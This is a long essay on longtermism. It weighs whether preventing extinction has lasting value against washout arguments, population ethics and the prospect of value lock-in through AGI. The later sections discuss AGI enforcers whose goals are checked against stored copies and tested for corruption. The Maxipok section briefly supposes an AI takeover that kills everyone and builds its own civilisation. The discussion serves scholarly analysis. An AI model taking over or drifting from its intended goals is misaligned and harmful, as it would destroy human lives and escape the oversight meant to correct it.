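Suppose, as in an earlier example, that extinction is permanent and an action adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation. The action produces 10,000 units of benefit if each of those years is worth 1 unit more than a year of extinction, 10,000 units of harm if each is worth 1 unit less, and neither if they are worth the same. Making survival ten times as stable would multiply any benefit or harm by ten.

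### Civilisations that last without staying good

At the end of his 2019 draft, Tarsney describes a possibility he calls "neutral attractors". The existence of a large interstellar civilisation might be a persistent state, while the existence of one with healthy norms and institutions is not. If civilisations move unpredictably between good and bad conditions, we could have a lasting effect on whether one exists and still barely change the expected value of the future.

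In the simplest case, every century of civilisation has an even chance of being worth +1 or −1. The expected value of one century is zero, and so is that of ten million. A larger population doesn't change this, because it increases the possible gains and losses equally.

A more realistic assumption is that a civilisation starts in good condition and has a 1 per cent chance per century of switching from good to bad, or from bad to good. The expected value of a century then halves about every 35 centuries. The entire future is worth about 50 good centuries in expectation, even if the civilisation lasts for ten million centuries.

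A small difference between the two chances changes this greatly. If the chance of recovery is 1.1 per cent per century and the chance of decline is still 1 per cent, the civilisation spends about 52 per cent of its time in good condition. An average century is then worth only about 0.05 of a good century, but ten million of them are worth about 476,000 good centuries. If decline is instead more likely by the same margin, the total is about as far below zero.

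So neutral attractors defeat the argument only if the good and the bad balance almost exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. But the calculation doesn't help someone who can't tell whether good or bad outcomes are more likely, because they don't know whether the huge total is positive or negative. Tarsney notes that a similar problem arises when we are unsure what kind of future we will get. Someone who thinks that wonderful futures full of simulated minds are exactly as likely as equally terrible ones should give the two together an expected value close to zero, even though the actual future could be extremely good or extremely bad.

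One reason to think survival tends to be better than extinction is that more people want to create happiness than want to create suffering. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if future agents are powerful enough to get what they want, this asymmetry makes their spread through space good in expectation, at least on many views that judge outcomes by well-being. The philosopher William MacAskill also draws optimistic conclusions from how people treat one another. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept a premise of this kind but reject his optimism.

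The asymmetry is real, but people can cause a great deal of suffering without wanting to. Factory farmers want cheap meat, and the animals suffer as a side effect. A civilisation could be bad overall because people were indifferent, even if hardly anyone in it were cruel.

Even if we don't know whether the future will be good, we might want humanity to survive so that wiser people can decide later whether to expand into space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this adds little to the case for survival. In their view, most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we could now. They also point out that if we go extinct, others might settle space instead and do worse with it.

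### The moral assumptions

Two people who agree about what the future will contain can still disagree about whether it is better than extinction. Greaves and MacAskill initially assume total utilitarianism, which measures an outcome's value by adding up everyone's well-being. They also assume that people's lives will be significantly good on average. The argument for preventing extinction requires both that future people's lives be good and that their existence make the outcome better.

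Many philosophers deny that adding happy people makes the world better. According to person-affecting views, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would still be terrible for the people alive at the time, but it would not be worse for the people who never came to exist, so a longer lost future would not make extinction worse. On such a view, it hardly matters whether survival is persistent.

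Other views make the future look worse than that. Some philosophers think we have no reason to create a happy person but a strong reason not to create a miserable one. Others think suffering counts for more than happiness. To see how much this matters, suppose the future contains 100 trillion lives (10<sup>14</sup>), of which 99 per cent are worth +1 each and 1 per cent are worth −1.

| How the view counts future lives | Value of this future |
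|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering count equally | +98 trillion |
| Suffering counts 10 times as much | +89 trillion |
| Suffering counts 200 times as much | −101 trillion |
| Only miserable lives count | −1 trillion |
| Neither happy nor miserable future lives count | 0 |

In this example, suffering has to count 99 times as much as happiness before the future becomes worse than nothing. If the average miserable life were much more intense than the average happy one, a smaller weight would be enough. On the fourth view, no such weight is needed, because any future that contains miserable people is worse than nothing, however many happy people live alongside them.

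Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, concludes that the value of preventing extinction depends partly on our relative confidence in total utilitarianism and asymmetric views, and also on how often catastrophes lead to extinction. Rozendal expects a catastrophe that humanity survives to leave the long-term future worse than if it had not happened. If humanity would survive most nuclear wars or pandemics, we therefore have a reason to prevent them that doesn't depend on survival being better than extinction.

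Greaves and MacAskill concede that the far-future case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about population, so they offer another example. Work on the safety of advanced AI could improve a future that will contain a vast population either way, and most theories imply that it is better for those people to have better lives. The exceptions are theories on which no two outcomes containing different people can be compared, which Greaves and MacAskill find implausible for that reason. They add that this work would still be worth doing if the future were bad in expectation, because it could make it less bad.

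This defends longtermism well, but not the argument about extinction, because it replaces the choice between survival and extinction with a choice between better and worse forms of survival. It therefore depends on whether good or bad values can be locked in.

Both examples also require that well-being matters equally whenever it occurs. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest preference for earlier well-being would defeat their argument. At a discount of 1 per cent a year, a life 1,000 years from now would count about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. They reject such discounting, as nearly all moral philosophers do. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38 per cent agreed that this discount rate should be zero.

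In *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, Chappell imagines people burning all the planet's fossil fuels to live in luxury for two centuries, leaving everyone afterwards with a hard life on a damaged Earth. He thinks this would be obviously wrong, and Schwitzgebel agrees that it would discount the future too steeply. But Schwitzgebel also thinks that giving no extra weight to people close to us has unattractive consequences.

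Longtermism is difficult to reject on moral grounds alone. Some critics think it would be false even if we had promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* proves that this position has severe theoretical problems, probably worse than those of accepting longtermism. He thinks critics would do better to argue that we have no promising ways to benefit so many future people.

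### Schwitzgebel's washout argument

Schwitzgebel (2023), in a draft of *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that our decisions should give no weight to what might happen more than a billion years from now, because we can't be justified in thinking that anything we do today will have a non-negligible good effect that far ahead. He gives three separate arguments, and the version accepted by the journal *Utilitas* (Schwitzgebel 2025) keeps all three.

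#### The infinite argument

On a straightforward reading of current physics, the universe will last forever, even after its heat death, when no usable energy is left. If you raise your hand now, you change the paths of some particles, which change the paths of others, and so on forever. Given infinite time, chance fluctuations will eventually produce whole new galaxies, and your raising your hand will affect what happens in them. Almost every action would then have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones.

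Suppose someone can give $1 million to an effective charity or use it to burn down a neighbour's house. If the foreseeable values of these actions are $m$ and $n$, their total values are $m + \infty - \infty$ and $n + \infty - \infty$. Neither sum is defined, so we can't say that the donation is better. Both totals remain undefined even if the physics is probably wrong, because a 0.1 per cent chance that it is right still adds $0.001 \times (\infty - \infty)$ to each.

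We also cannot assume that the later effects cancel out. If good and bad effects occur at random, their running total never settles at a fixed value, because a run of mostly good or mostly bad effects can last for any length of time.

This argument is not specific to persistent states. It would also prevent a donor from judging whether buying bednets is better than committing arson, so anyone who wants to count all the consequences of an action needs some way to set the infinite ripples aside. Longtermists could ignore everything after heat death because we know nothing about it. Schwitzgebel considers this reasonable but warns that it invites an earlier cut-off, since we may know nothing useful about the world in a billion years either. Whether an earlier cut-off is justified depends on how predictable the time before heat death is, which his other two arguments address.

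#### The cluelessness argument

Schwitzgebel next argues that we can't tell whether human extinction would make the world better or worse over a billion years. He supports this with two deliberately provocative stories.

In the first, humans will almost inevitably destroy themselves within 10,000 years. If they do it violently, they will take many other species with them. If they stop having children now, they will leave behind a healthy planet where dolphins and other animals can flourish. Suppose that a year on Earth is worth $X$ with humans and other thriving species, $X/100$ with the other species alone, and $X/200$ on a planet that humans have wrecked. Over a billion years, the totals are

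$$\text{humans continue: } 10^4 X + 10^9 \times \frac{X}{200} \approx 5 \times 10^6 X$$

$$\text{humans leave peacefully now: } 10^9 \times \frac{X}{100} = 10^7 X$$

A peaceful exit is about twice as good as continuing, but only if self-destruction is nearly certain. If humans had even a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting the whole billion years, continuing would be the better choice. Schwitzgebel expects this reply, and answers that if humans went extinct, a gentler and less technological species might evolve and might have a better chance of lasting a billion years than we do. The comparison then depends on which of two very small chances is larger.

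In the second story, a nuclear war frightens humanity into taking extinction seriously. The war has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If humanity survives, the risk of extinction falls from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving that long is 13.3 per cent without the war and 14.0 per cent with it.

The war improves the odds of survival only if people remain more careful for about 5,000 years, which is as long as recorded history. If the risk returned to 2 per cent after 1,000 years, the war would lower the chance of survival to 12.7 per cent. Schwitzgebel's story thus depends on a change in attitudes lasting much longer than such changes usually do.

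He wants to show how easily we can invent stories about the far future and attach numbers to them, and how poorly we can judge between them. He isn't recommending extinction or nuclear war. He recognises that he can't just show that good and bad effects are nearly equally likely, because with trillions of lives at stake, a split of 50.1 to 49.9 would still strongly favour one side. He therefore claims that we should treat good and bad effects as exactly balanced, or else give up on expected value for such questions.

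On the cluelessness argument, even if survival and extinction were both perfectly stable states, we would have no reason to prefer survival to extinction, or the reverse. But Schwitzgebel makes an exception for obliterating the Earth entirely. He thinks it would be reasonable to expect that to make the next billion years much worse. So his doubts about ordinary extinction depend heavily on the value of what would live here after us.

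#### Chappell's replies

Chappell's post answers an earlier version of these arguments, which Schwitzgebel published on his blog in January 2022. Chappell agrees that if a nuclear war were the only way to save humanity, that would change whether we ought to avoid it. But he doesn't find that scenario remotely credible. Two years into Covid, governments were failing to invest seriously in preventing the next pandemic, so he doubts that a rebuilt civilisation would learn much from a disaster centuries in its past. The war might also prevent advanced civilisation from ever returning.

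Chappell replies more generally that we should presume that things such as knowledge, wealth and liberal institutions are good for the long run, and that things such as existential risks and severe environmental damage are bad for it. Anyone can imagine a case in which a good thing turns out badly. He compares relying on such cases to refusing to save a drowning child because the child might grow up to be another Hitler.

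Schwitzgebel answered in the comments that his examples are much less far-fetched than that. He argued that greater knowledge and wealth give people more power to destroy themselves, which plausibly makes the 21st century more dangerous than the 17th. Chappell accepted that particular technologies create new risks, but said that each such case needs a special explanation, while the claim that more capable people can solve more problems does not.

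Schwitzgebel's argument is the stronger one on economic growth. On Ord's figures, nearly all of today's extinction risk comes from technology, so the exception is at least as important as the rule. But whether or not growth is good, the case for preventing extinction needs only the presumption that a world with people will go better than one without them. The dolphin story is a fairly weak reason to set that presumption aside, and nobody has shown that the chances balance exactly.

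#### The negligibility argument

Schwitzgebel's last argument is that even if we could tell which actions are more likely to do good than harm, their expected effect after a billion years would still be tiny.

He considers a $100,000 donation that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a trillion extra happy lives after the first billion years, a one-in-ten-trillion chance of leading to ten trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the donation adds 39 expected lives if the number of extra lives can't exceed 10<sup>50</sup>. But if the first chance is one in ten quadrillion, and each tenfold increase in lives is 20 times less likely than the last, the donation adds only 0.0002 expected lives, even with no upper limit.

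Schwitzgebel thinks the second set of numbers is much closer to the truth. One voter among ten million has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election. One in a trillion is only 100,000 times smaller, which seems far too optimistic for an effect that has to last a billion years despite other people's plans.

He then estimates that a good effect with a 50 per cent chance of disappearing each century would have about a one in 10<sup>3,000,000</sup> chance of lasting a billion years. This is a reasonable model of a long causal chain, in which the donation leads to one event, which leads to another, and any broken link ends the effect. Most ordinary policies probably work like this. But survival is a persistent state, so the effect of preventing extinction continues without further luck until something destroys or replaces the civilisation.

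Schwitzgebel also considers a case closer to this. He grants a 1 per cent chance that if humanity survives the next 10,000 years, it will nearly eliminate existential risk and lock in good values. After that, he assumes a 1 per cent chance per million years that things go wrong. If humanity does reach safety, the chance that the good effects last a billion years is then only 0.004 per cent, which must be multiplied by the 1 per cent chance of reaching safety.

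His arithmetic is right, but nearly all the value of such a future would come earlier. A civilisation with a 1 per cent risk per million years lasts about 100 million years on average, and more than 99.99 per cent of its expected years fall within the first billion. A 1 per cent chance of this future amounts to about a million expected years, the same as Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate.

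The argument from persistent states could still hold in a case that Schwitzgebel considers extremely optimistic. In that case, an effect has a one-in-ten chance of lasting through each million years, and so one chance in 10<sup>1000</sup> of lasting a billion. If we treat this as a constant hazard rate, the effect lasts about 430,000 years on average, far longer than the research grant in Tarsney's example needs if people settle the stars.

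The argument is therefore strong against anyone who relies on the world a billion years from now, but much weaker against someone who cares about the next million years.

Stability also makes very large outcomes more likely than Schwitzgebel's steeply falling chances suggest. At ten billion lives per century, a trillion lives take 10,000 years and 100 trillion take a million years. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent per million years, the chance of surviving that long is 99.99 per cent for the first and 99 per cent for the second. Such outcomes are improbable mainly because humanity may never become that safe.

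### Careful guesses or no guesses

Schwitzgebel presented his arguments in 2024 at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, then the main academic centre for longtermism research. Several audience members thought we should make humble estimates of the very far future, discount them heavily for overconfidence, and act on what is left. In *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024), Schwitzgebel replies that we would do better not to make the estimates at all.

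One of his reasons is that thinking takes effort, and it may not be worth even a millisecond if it improves a decision by only a quadrillionth of a life. This reason assumes the negligibility argument is correct, so it can't persuade anyone who rejects that argument. He also worries that thinking about the remote future encourages bad habits, such as rationalisation or authoritarian fantasies, but he admits that this is speculative and that such thinking might encourage good habits too.

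His stronger reason is that these estimates add error. Suppose someone decides on ordinary evidence that one action is better than another, and then consults a horoscope. If it favours the same action, nothing changes, and if it favours the other, it can only lead them away from their best judgement. Now suppose the horoscope contains a tiny amount of real information, so that its prediction of trillions of extra lives should count as a trillionth of a life. In practice, someone who has just spent a week thinking about trillions of lives is unlikely to discount them by a factor of 10<sup>24</sup>.

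This is a sensible warning about human psychology, and it applies even to people who accept expected value in theory. But how much we should discount an estimate depends on how good it is. For example, the guess that civilisation will be less likely to exist in 10,000 years if it nearly dies out this century is much better than a baseless prediction.

Schwitzgebel supports much of what his longtermist opponents want to do about AI and climate change, because he thinks we can make uncertain but useful guesses about the next thousand years. Chappell supports many of the same actions but thinks the far future makes them much more important. This difference matters when those actions compete with other good causes for money.

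### Whether we can tell what lowers the risk

Even if survival is better than extinction, we still have to know which actions make it more likely. Tarsney calls doubt about this "immediate cluelessness". Even his deliberately tiny estimate of what $1 million can achieve could be too optimistic. The world may be so chaotic that we can't predict the effects of our efforts over a few decades, or its course may already be so fixed that we can hardly change it.

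Persistence makes this problem more serious, because if a project meant to protect humanity raises the risk of extinction, the harm lasts as long as the benefit would have.

Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. They would probably never have thought of promoting science, which seems much more important to us. People today may be missing something just as important.

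Greaves and MacAskill answer that we can allow for possibilities we haven't thought of without abandoning expected value, and that a decision can be reasonable even if later knowledge shows it to have been wrong. They also distinguish AI safety work from the case of a shopper who might accidentally cause the birth of a tyrant. The shopper's remote effects are pure chance, whereas people who work on AI safety are trying to make AI safer. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that such work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

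If that is right, the possibility of backfiring reduces the value of trying to reduce extinction risk but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to lower the risk. Since estimates of what money can achieve differ by a factor of millions, losing four fifths of the benefit would seldom change the conclusion.

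The objection is harder to answer if we can't settle on a figure like 60 per cent. We may have serious reasons to expect both success and failure, with no obvious way to weigh them. Publishing safety research, for example, might help every developer avoid accidents, or it might make dangerous systems reliable enough to sell sooner. We may then have only a range of probabilities that leaves open whether the expected effect is good or bad, as in DiGiovanni's objection to Chappell. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range is wide enough to defeat their argument, but they admit this is less clear than the same claim about exact probabilities.

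They also suggest that a society unsure what to do could pay for research into which interventions work, or save money in a fund until someone finds a good one. A critic who claims that we can't influence the far future would have to argue that nobody is ever likely to find such an intervention. This makes complete pessimism hard to defend, though a sceptic could ask how we know that later governments would use the findings or the money well.

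The objection is also much weaker against some projects than others. Astronomers can check whether they have found an asteroid and calculate its path without having to predict how companies or governments will react. AI safety has by far the highest estimated benefit per dollar in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison, but that estimate depends much more on such predictions.

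## Whether differences within a surviving civilisation can persist too

The two-state model treats survival as a single state, but a surviving civilisation could turn out in very different ways. Suppose it is equally likely to settle into a good condition worth 100 units or a mediocre one worth 40. Survival is then worth 70 units on average, and if extinction is worth nothing, raising the probability of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.7. If survival is almost certain anyway, moving one percentage point of probability from the mediocre condition to the good one is worth 0.6. That is nearly as valuable as reducing extinction risk by one percentage point, but only if both conditions last about as long as civilisation does.

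The difference between the two conditions ends if the civilisation dies out and fades if societies switch between them. Let $s$ be the yearly chance that a good society becomes mediocre, plus the yearly chance that a mediocre one becomes good. By the same reasoning as for extinction, the difference lasts $1/(a+s)$ years on average, where $a$ is the hazard rate. At the table's hazard rate of $10^{-6}$ per year, preventing extinction makes a difference for about a million years if nothing replaces us.

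| Combined yearly chance of switching, $s$ | Average duration of the difference |
|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 100 years |
| $10^{-4}$ | 9,900 years |
| $10^{-6}$ | 500,000 years |
| $10^{-8}$ | 990,000 years |

Extinction is therefore a special case only if $s$ is always much larger than $a$.

### Persistence scepticism

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name "persistence scepticism" for the view that everything short of extinction eventually washes out, including world wars, global dictatorships and revolutions in moral values. (Tarsney uses the same name more broadly, for any doubt that the effects of longtermist projects will last.)

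Tarsney leans towards a mild version. He suggests that reforms of institutions and changes in social values are relatively easy to undo, and relatively easy to achieve later if we fail now. Suppose a country makes its courts independent. A later government might reverse the reform, and if the reform had failed, a later generation might have succeeded. If reversal and later success each have a 1 per cent chance per year, the reform makes a difference for only 50 years on average.

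If humanity settles the stars, the value of a lasting difference falls with roughly the fourth power of its decay rate. A reform whose effect decays ten times as fast as the effect of preventing extinction would have to be about 10,000 times as likely to succeed, or matter 10,000 times as much each year, to be worth the same.

Tarsney offers this as an intuition and doesn't estimate the rates. He also allows for exceptions. Some features of a society might become very hard to change after a certain date, and anyone who knew which ones could influence them before then. A constitution might last if it were strong enough to resist bad leaders and flexible enough to cope with new circumstances. He worries that we understand societies too poorly to recognise these opportunities.

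### Why the future might be more stable than the past

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that scepticism about such persistence relies too heavily on the past. Societies have always changed, but they could still settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball eventually drops into a slot.

MacAskill thinks societies have kept changing for two main reasons. People who want to control the future die, and they can't determine what their successors will value or build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Their plans also fail because of new inventions, natural disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people do, could lead to technologies that remove most of these obstacles.

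The result could be lock-in, in which a surviving civilisation enters a state of values, institutions or power that it is extremely unlikely to leave. Leaving may still be possible, for example if a ruler could change the society but never wants to.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed treatment of the subject. It defines lock-in in terms of predictability. A feature of civilisation is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterwards. On this definition, a locked-in society can keep changing, for example by going through an endless cycle of boom and bust.

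Even a permanent state does not support the argument if it would have come about anyway. MacAskill therefore requires that an effect could easily have failed to happen, that it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that it predictably changes the expected value of the future.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related distinction between two ways values could stop changing in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. A single power could take over the world and impose its own values, or many groups could compete until the values best suited to competition prevail. If competition always favours the same values, they could last for a billion years without anyone today having any influence over them.

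### Institutions enforced by advanced AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a single power might take over and stay in control. In MacAskill's retelling, a dominant country, company or alliance wants a particular constitution to last for ever, so it trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal. It puts the AGI in charge of the state, or builds every police and military machine to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. It stores copies of the AGI in many places and regularly reloads the original to check that the versions in use, which learn as they work, still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

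Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, without either ruling the world, if each could verify that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty.

For this to work, the AGI must have the intended goal from the start. Extra copies protect it from fire or war but not from a mistake in training, which every copy would share.

The meaning of the constitution would also have to stay fixed as the world changes. Suppose it gives every citizen one vote, and a digital citizen then makes a thousand copies of herself. The society can ask the original AGI whether each copy gets a vote, but its makers may never have considered the question, and its answer could transform the society. The constitution's wording might then last, but little of what made it good or bad would.

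Hanson doubts that an immortal power would have stable values. Cities, firms and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing what it does, and it tends to stop working properly over time. These examples show that immortality isn't enough to keep values stable. They are weaker evidence against Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's proposal, because a city can't be compared with a working copy of its founders.

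Hanson also raises the more serious objection that an AGI's values may not be a separate part of it that could stay the same while everything else changed. If an AGI's goals depend on its concepts and beliefs, it may be unable to keep learning without its goals shifting. An AGI that stopped learning would avoid this problem, but it might not cope with new threats.

He also doubts that any one power would get far enough ahead to take over the world. Even if one did, he expects it to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That limit hardly affects the argument, because a difference lasting even about a million years would be enough for most of the calculations in favour of longtermism.

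#### Rulers who never die and subjects who never object

AGI could help values last in other ways. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. There would never be a succession crisis, and nobody in power would want a change.

People change their minds over a lifetime, and a ruler who lived for a million years would have many opportunities to do so. Copies of him doing different jobs might also develop different interests and start to quarrel. MacAskill answers that future people may be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to do something similar with the accepted opinions of their day. Such an edit would prevent a change of mind only if people also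 chose to keep it, for example by adding a preference for never undoing it.

A regime could also design its subjects to be loyal. Most new minds may be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictatorship would then not need secret police, because nobody would want to rebel. Even without a dictator, each generation might pass on its moral views so faithfully that moral progress stops. That would require every group that creates new minds to want them to conform. A few groups that preferred independent-minded children could reintroduce change, unless someone had the power to stop them.

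### A division of space that defenders can hold

Outside conquest has ended many regimes, but a world government would face no outsiders. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes how several powers might also become safe from one another. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking it, each group could keep whatever systems it first acquired, even against a much richer aggressor. Defence may be easier because it is hard to hit a particular target from light-years away, and because defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy everything of value if anyone attacked.

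How people first divide space would then matter for as long as the groups last. If star systems go to whoever arrives first, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins will own nearly everything. If an authority auctions them, the richest groups will. Later sales and gifts could change who owns what, but the outcome would still depend heavily on the starting shares.

MacAskill thinks space settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress, whereas Thorstad forecasts that settling space will take many millennia. MacAskill estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in a few minutes or hours to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

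For the borders to last, defenders must keep their advantage through every future invention. MacAskill acknowledges that all such advantages have been temporary so far, as with castles and trenches. He thinks this could change once civilisation has invented nearly everything it ever will, because no new weapon would then remove the advantage. That is possible, but we don't know whether the final set of technologies will favour defence. The threat to destroy resources also deters only attackers who want the resources, so it would not stop an enemy who only wanted the defenders dead.

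A secure border also doesn't prevent change from within. Settlers could hold the same star for a million years while their government and religion changed hundreds of times. Signals take tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy, so a distant capital couldn't keep its settlements alike by sending orders. Defensible borders can therefore preserve each group's share of space, but the group's values will probably persist only if something else preserves them, such as AI enforcers that travel with the settlers.

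### From ten years in power to a million

Lock-in might begin before any of these technologies exist. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for 10 years and uses that time to secure itself for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Such a regime could last a million years without ever being completely secure. If each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods add up to more than a million years, and a regime with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period would have a 17 per cent chance of lasting that long. If it instead had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be about 1 in 38,000.

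Whether these differences persist therefore depends on whether power becomes more secure the longer someone holds it. MacAskill gives many examples of rulers who tried to make their power or ideology permanent, but these are better evidence that people will try than that they will succeed. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. Hitler's and Pol Pot's regimes soon fell. The clearest success was the destruction of the Cathar religion, which had disappeared from Europe by 1350, after a crusade that began in 1209 killed about 200,000 people in southern France.

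*Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought published in January 2026, argues that lock-in is reasonably likely to happen this century, and at least as likely as extinction, but it gives no calculation. A sceptic can accept that advanced AI may come soon and still doubt that anyone will control it, take over with it and keep the same goals afterwards. But even a modest chance that all this happens makes it hard to be confident in persistence scepticism.

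### Telling a locked-in state from a long-lived one

A state's age is weak evidence of whether it is locked in. MacAskill notes that the liberal values in the American constitution have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. But if such values had a 0.9 per cent chance of disappearing each year, and so an average lifetime of only about 110 years, they would still have had a one in ten chance of lasting this long. To show from age alone that a state lasts a million years on average, we would need a record of more than two million years.

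To show that a state was locked in, investigators would need to identify what could end it. They would have to examine what ended similar states, including disputed successions, revolts, conquests, inventions and changes of heart, and show that each cause had become extremely rare. The rates of these causes add up, so a single neglected one is enough to prevent lock-in. If a regime had eliminated all of them except succession disputes, and those had a one-in-1,000 chance of bringing it down each year, it would last only about 1,000 years on average.

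If the state recovered from serious shocks, such as the death of its leader or the loss of half its machines, that would be evidence that it can last. Engineers could also try to corrupt an AI enforcer, or give it strange cases and compare its answers with those of the stored original. Passing such tests would be much better evidence than centuries of calm, but the tests could cover only dangers that somebody had thought of.

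We would also need evidence that history could have turned out differently. If separate societies with different starting points all arrived at the same institutions, those institutions might be very stable, but founding them earlier would make only a temporary difference.

### Maxipok and maximising survival alone

If persistence scepticism were true, people who care about the far future might seem to have a simple rule to follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed one, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that either wipes out humanity and its successors too early or permanently ruins most of what they could have achieved.

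*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that scepticism doesn't support this rule. A permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even though civilisation survives, but a sceptic thinks all dictatorships eventually fade. Scepticism supports only the narrower rule of maximising the probability that human-originating civilisation survives.

The two rules differ most over AI. If an AI killed everyone and went on to build a civilisation, human-originating civilisation would have survived, so the narrower rule gives no reason to prevent the takeover. Anyone who thinks the takeover would be bad for the far future must judge that the AI's civilisation would remain worse than ours. MacAskill doesn't see why someone could confidently make that judgement but have no view about whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. One possible reason is that an AI without consciousness might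 create nothing of value, which would be a much larger difference than any between two human governments.

MacAskill also thinks that preventing extinction depends on such comparisons more than people realise. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation on Earth at more than 50 per cent. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. That leaves roughly a 25 per cent chance that it stays empty. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would be worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears. (The reduction is smaller if our own civilisation would probably have ended before they arrived.)

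#### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok could be right for a different reason. Perhaps almost every possible future is either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, so the only way to improve the future is to avoid the worthless ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy and considers three arguments for it.

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind.

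Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, and that most surviving civilisations would come close to it. Even if so, suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, so bad futures could differ enormously in how bad they are.

The best uses of resources might also be thousands of times as valuable as ordinary ones, so that only civilisations devoted to them would have much value. *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves this open but replies that different groups may divide the resources between them. If groups that use resources well control 30 per cent of space, the future could have about 30 per cent of its possible value, and a slightly larger share would make it slightly better. This reply is strongest if there are only a few groups. With millions of independent groups, good and bad uses might average out to much the same total whatever we did.

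None of these arguments makes Dichotomy likely. Bostrom did not need it to hold exactly, because he offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb. He also said the concept of existential risk would be less useful if futures varied continuously in value.

### When preventing extinction makes the future worse

To compare the two ways of improving the future, *Beyond Existential Risk* splits an action's value into two parts. Let $P_b$ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing useful, and $K_b$ the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Let $P_x$ and $K_x$ be the same quantities if we take action $x$. The gain in expected value is

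$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. Maxipok is based only on existential impact.

The paper's main example is a world in which small terrorist groups can make biological weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, which would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

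Suppose a surviving future without the world government is worth 100. Then $P_b$ is 0.99, $P_x$ is 1, $K_b$ is 100 and $K_x$ is 95. The existential impact is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, and the trajectory impact is $1 \times (95 - 100) = -5$. The net change is −4, a loss of 4 per cent of the value of a surviving future without the world government. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government, because a loss of 5 per cent is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

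The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the loss being permanent. If every year is worth the same and the authoritarian effects last only a fraction $f$ of the future, the net change is $1 - 5f$. The world government is then better if its bad effects last less than a fifth of the future. In a future of a million years, they would have to last more than 200,000 years to outweigh a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

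The example also counts only one century of risk, although the weapons would presumably still exist afterwards. If the risk without a world government stayed at 1 per cent in every century, a civilisation that would otherwise last 10,000 centuries would last only about 99 on average. With the government it would last all 10,000, which after the 5 per cent loss are worth as much as 9,500 centuries without the government. The world government is the worse choice only if people would soon have found another defence against the weapons.

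Other actions could improve the future's trajectory with less danger of this kind. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests postponing decisions that would be hard to reverse, for instance by requiring countries to regularly renew treaties on the rights of digital minds, or by temporarily banning claims to territory in space. Postponement is attractive because we don't need to know which values are best, only that later decisions are likely to be wiser. But someone has to enforce the delay, and Hanson warns that any central power strong enough to hold back competition while humanity deliberates could itself cause the lock-in the delay was meant to prevent.
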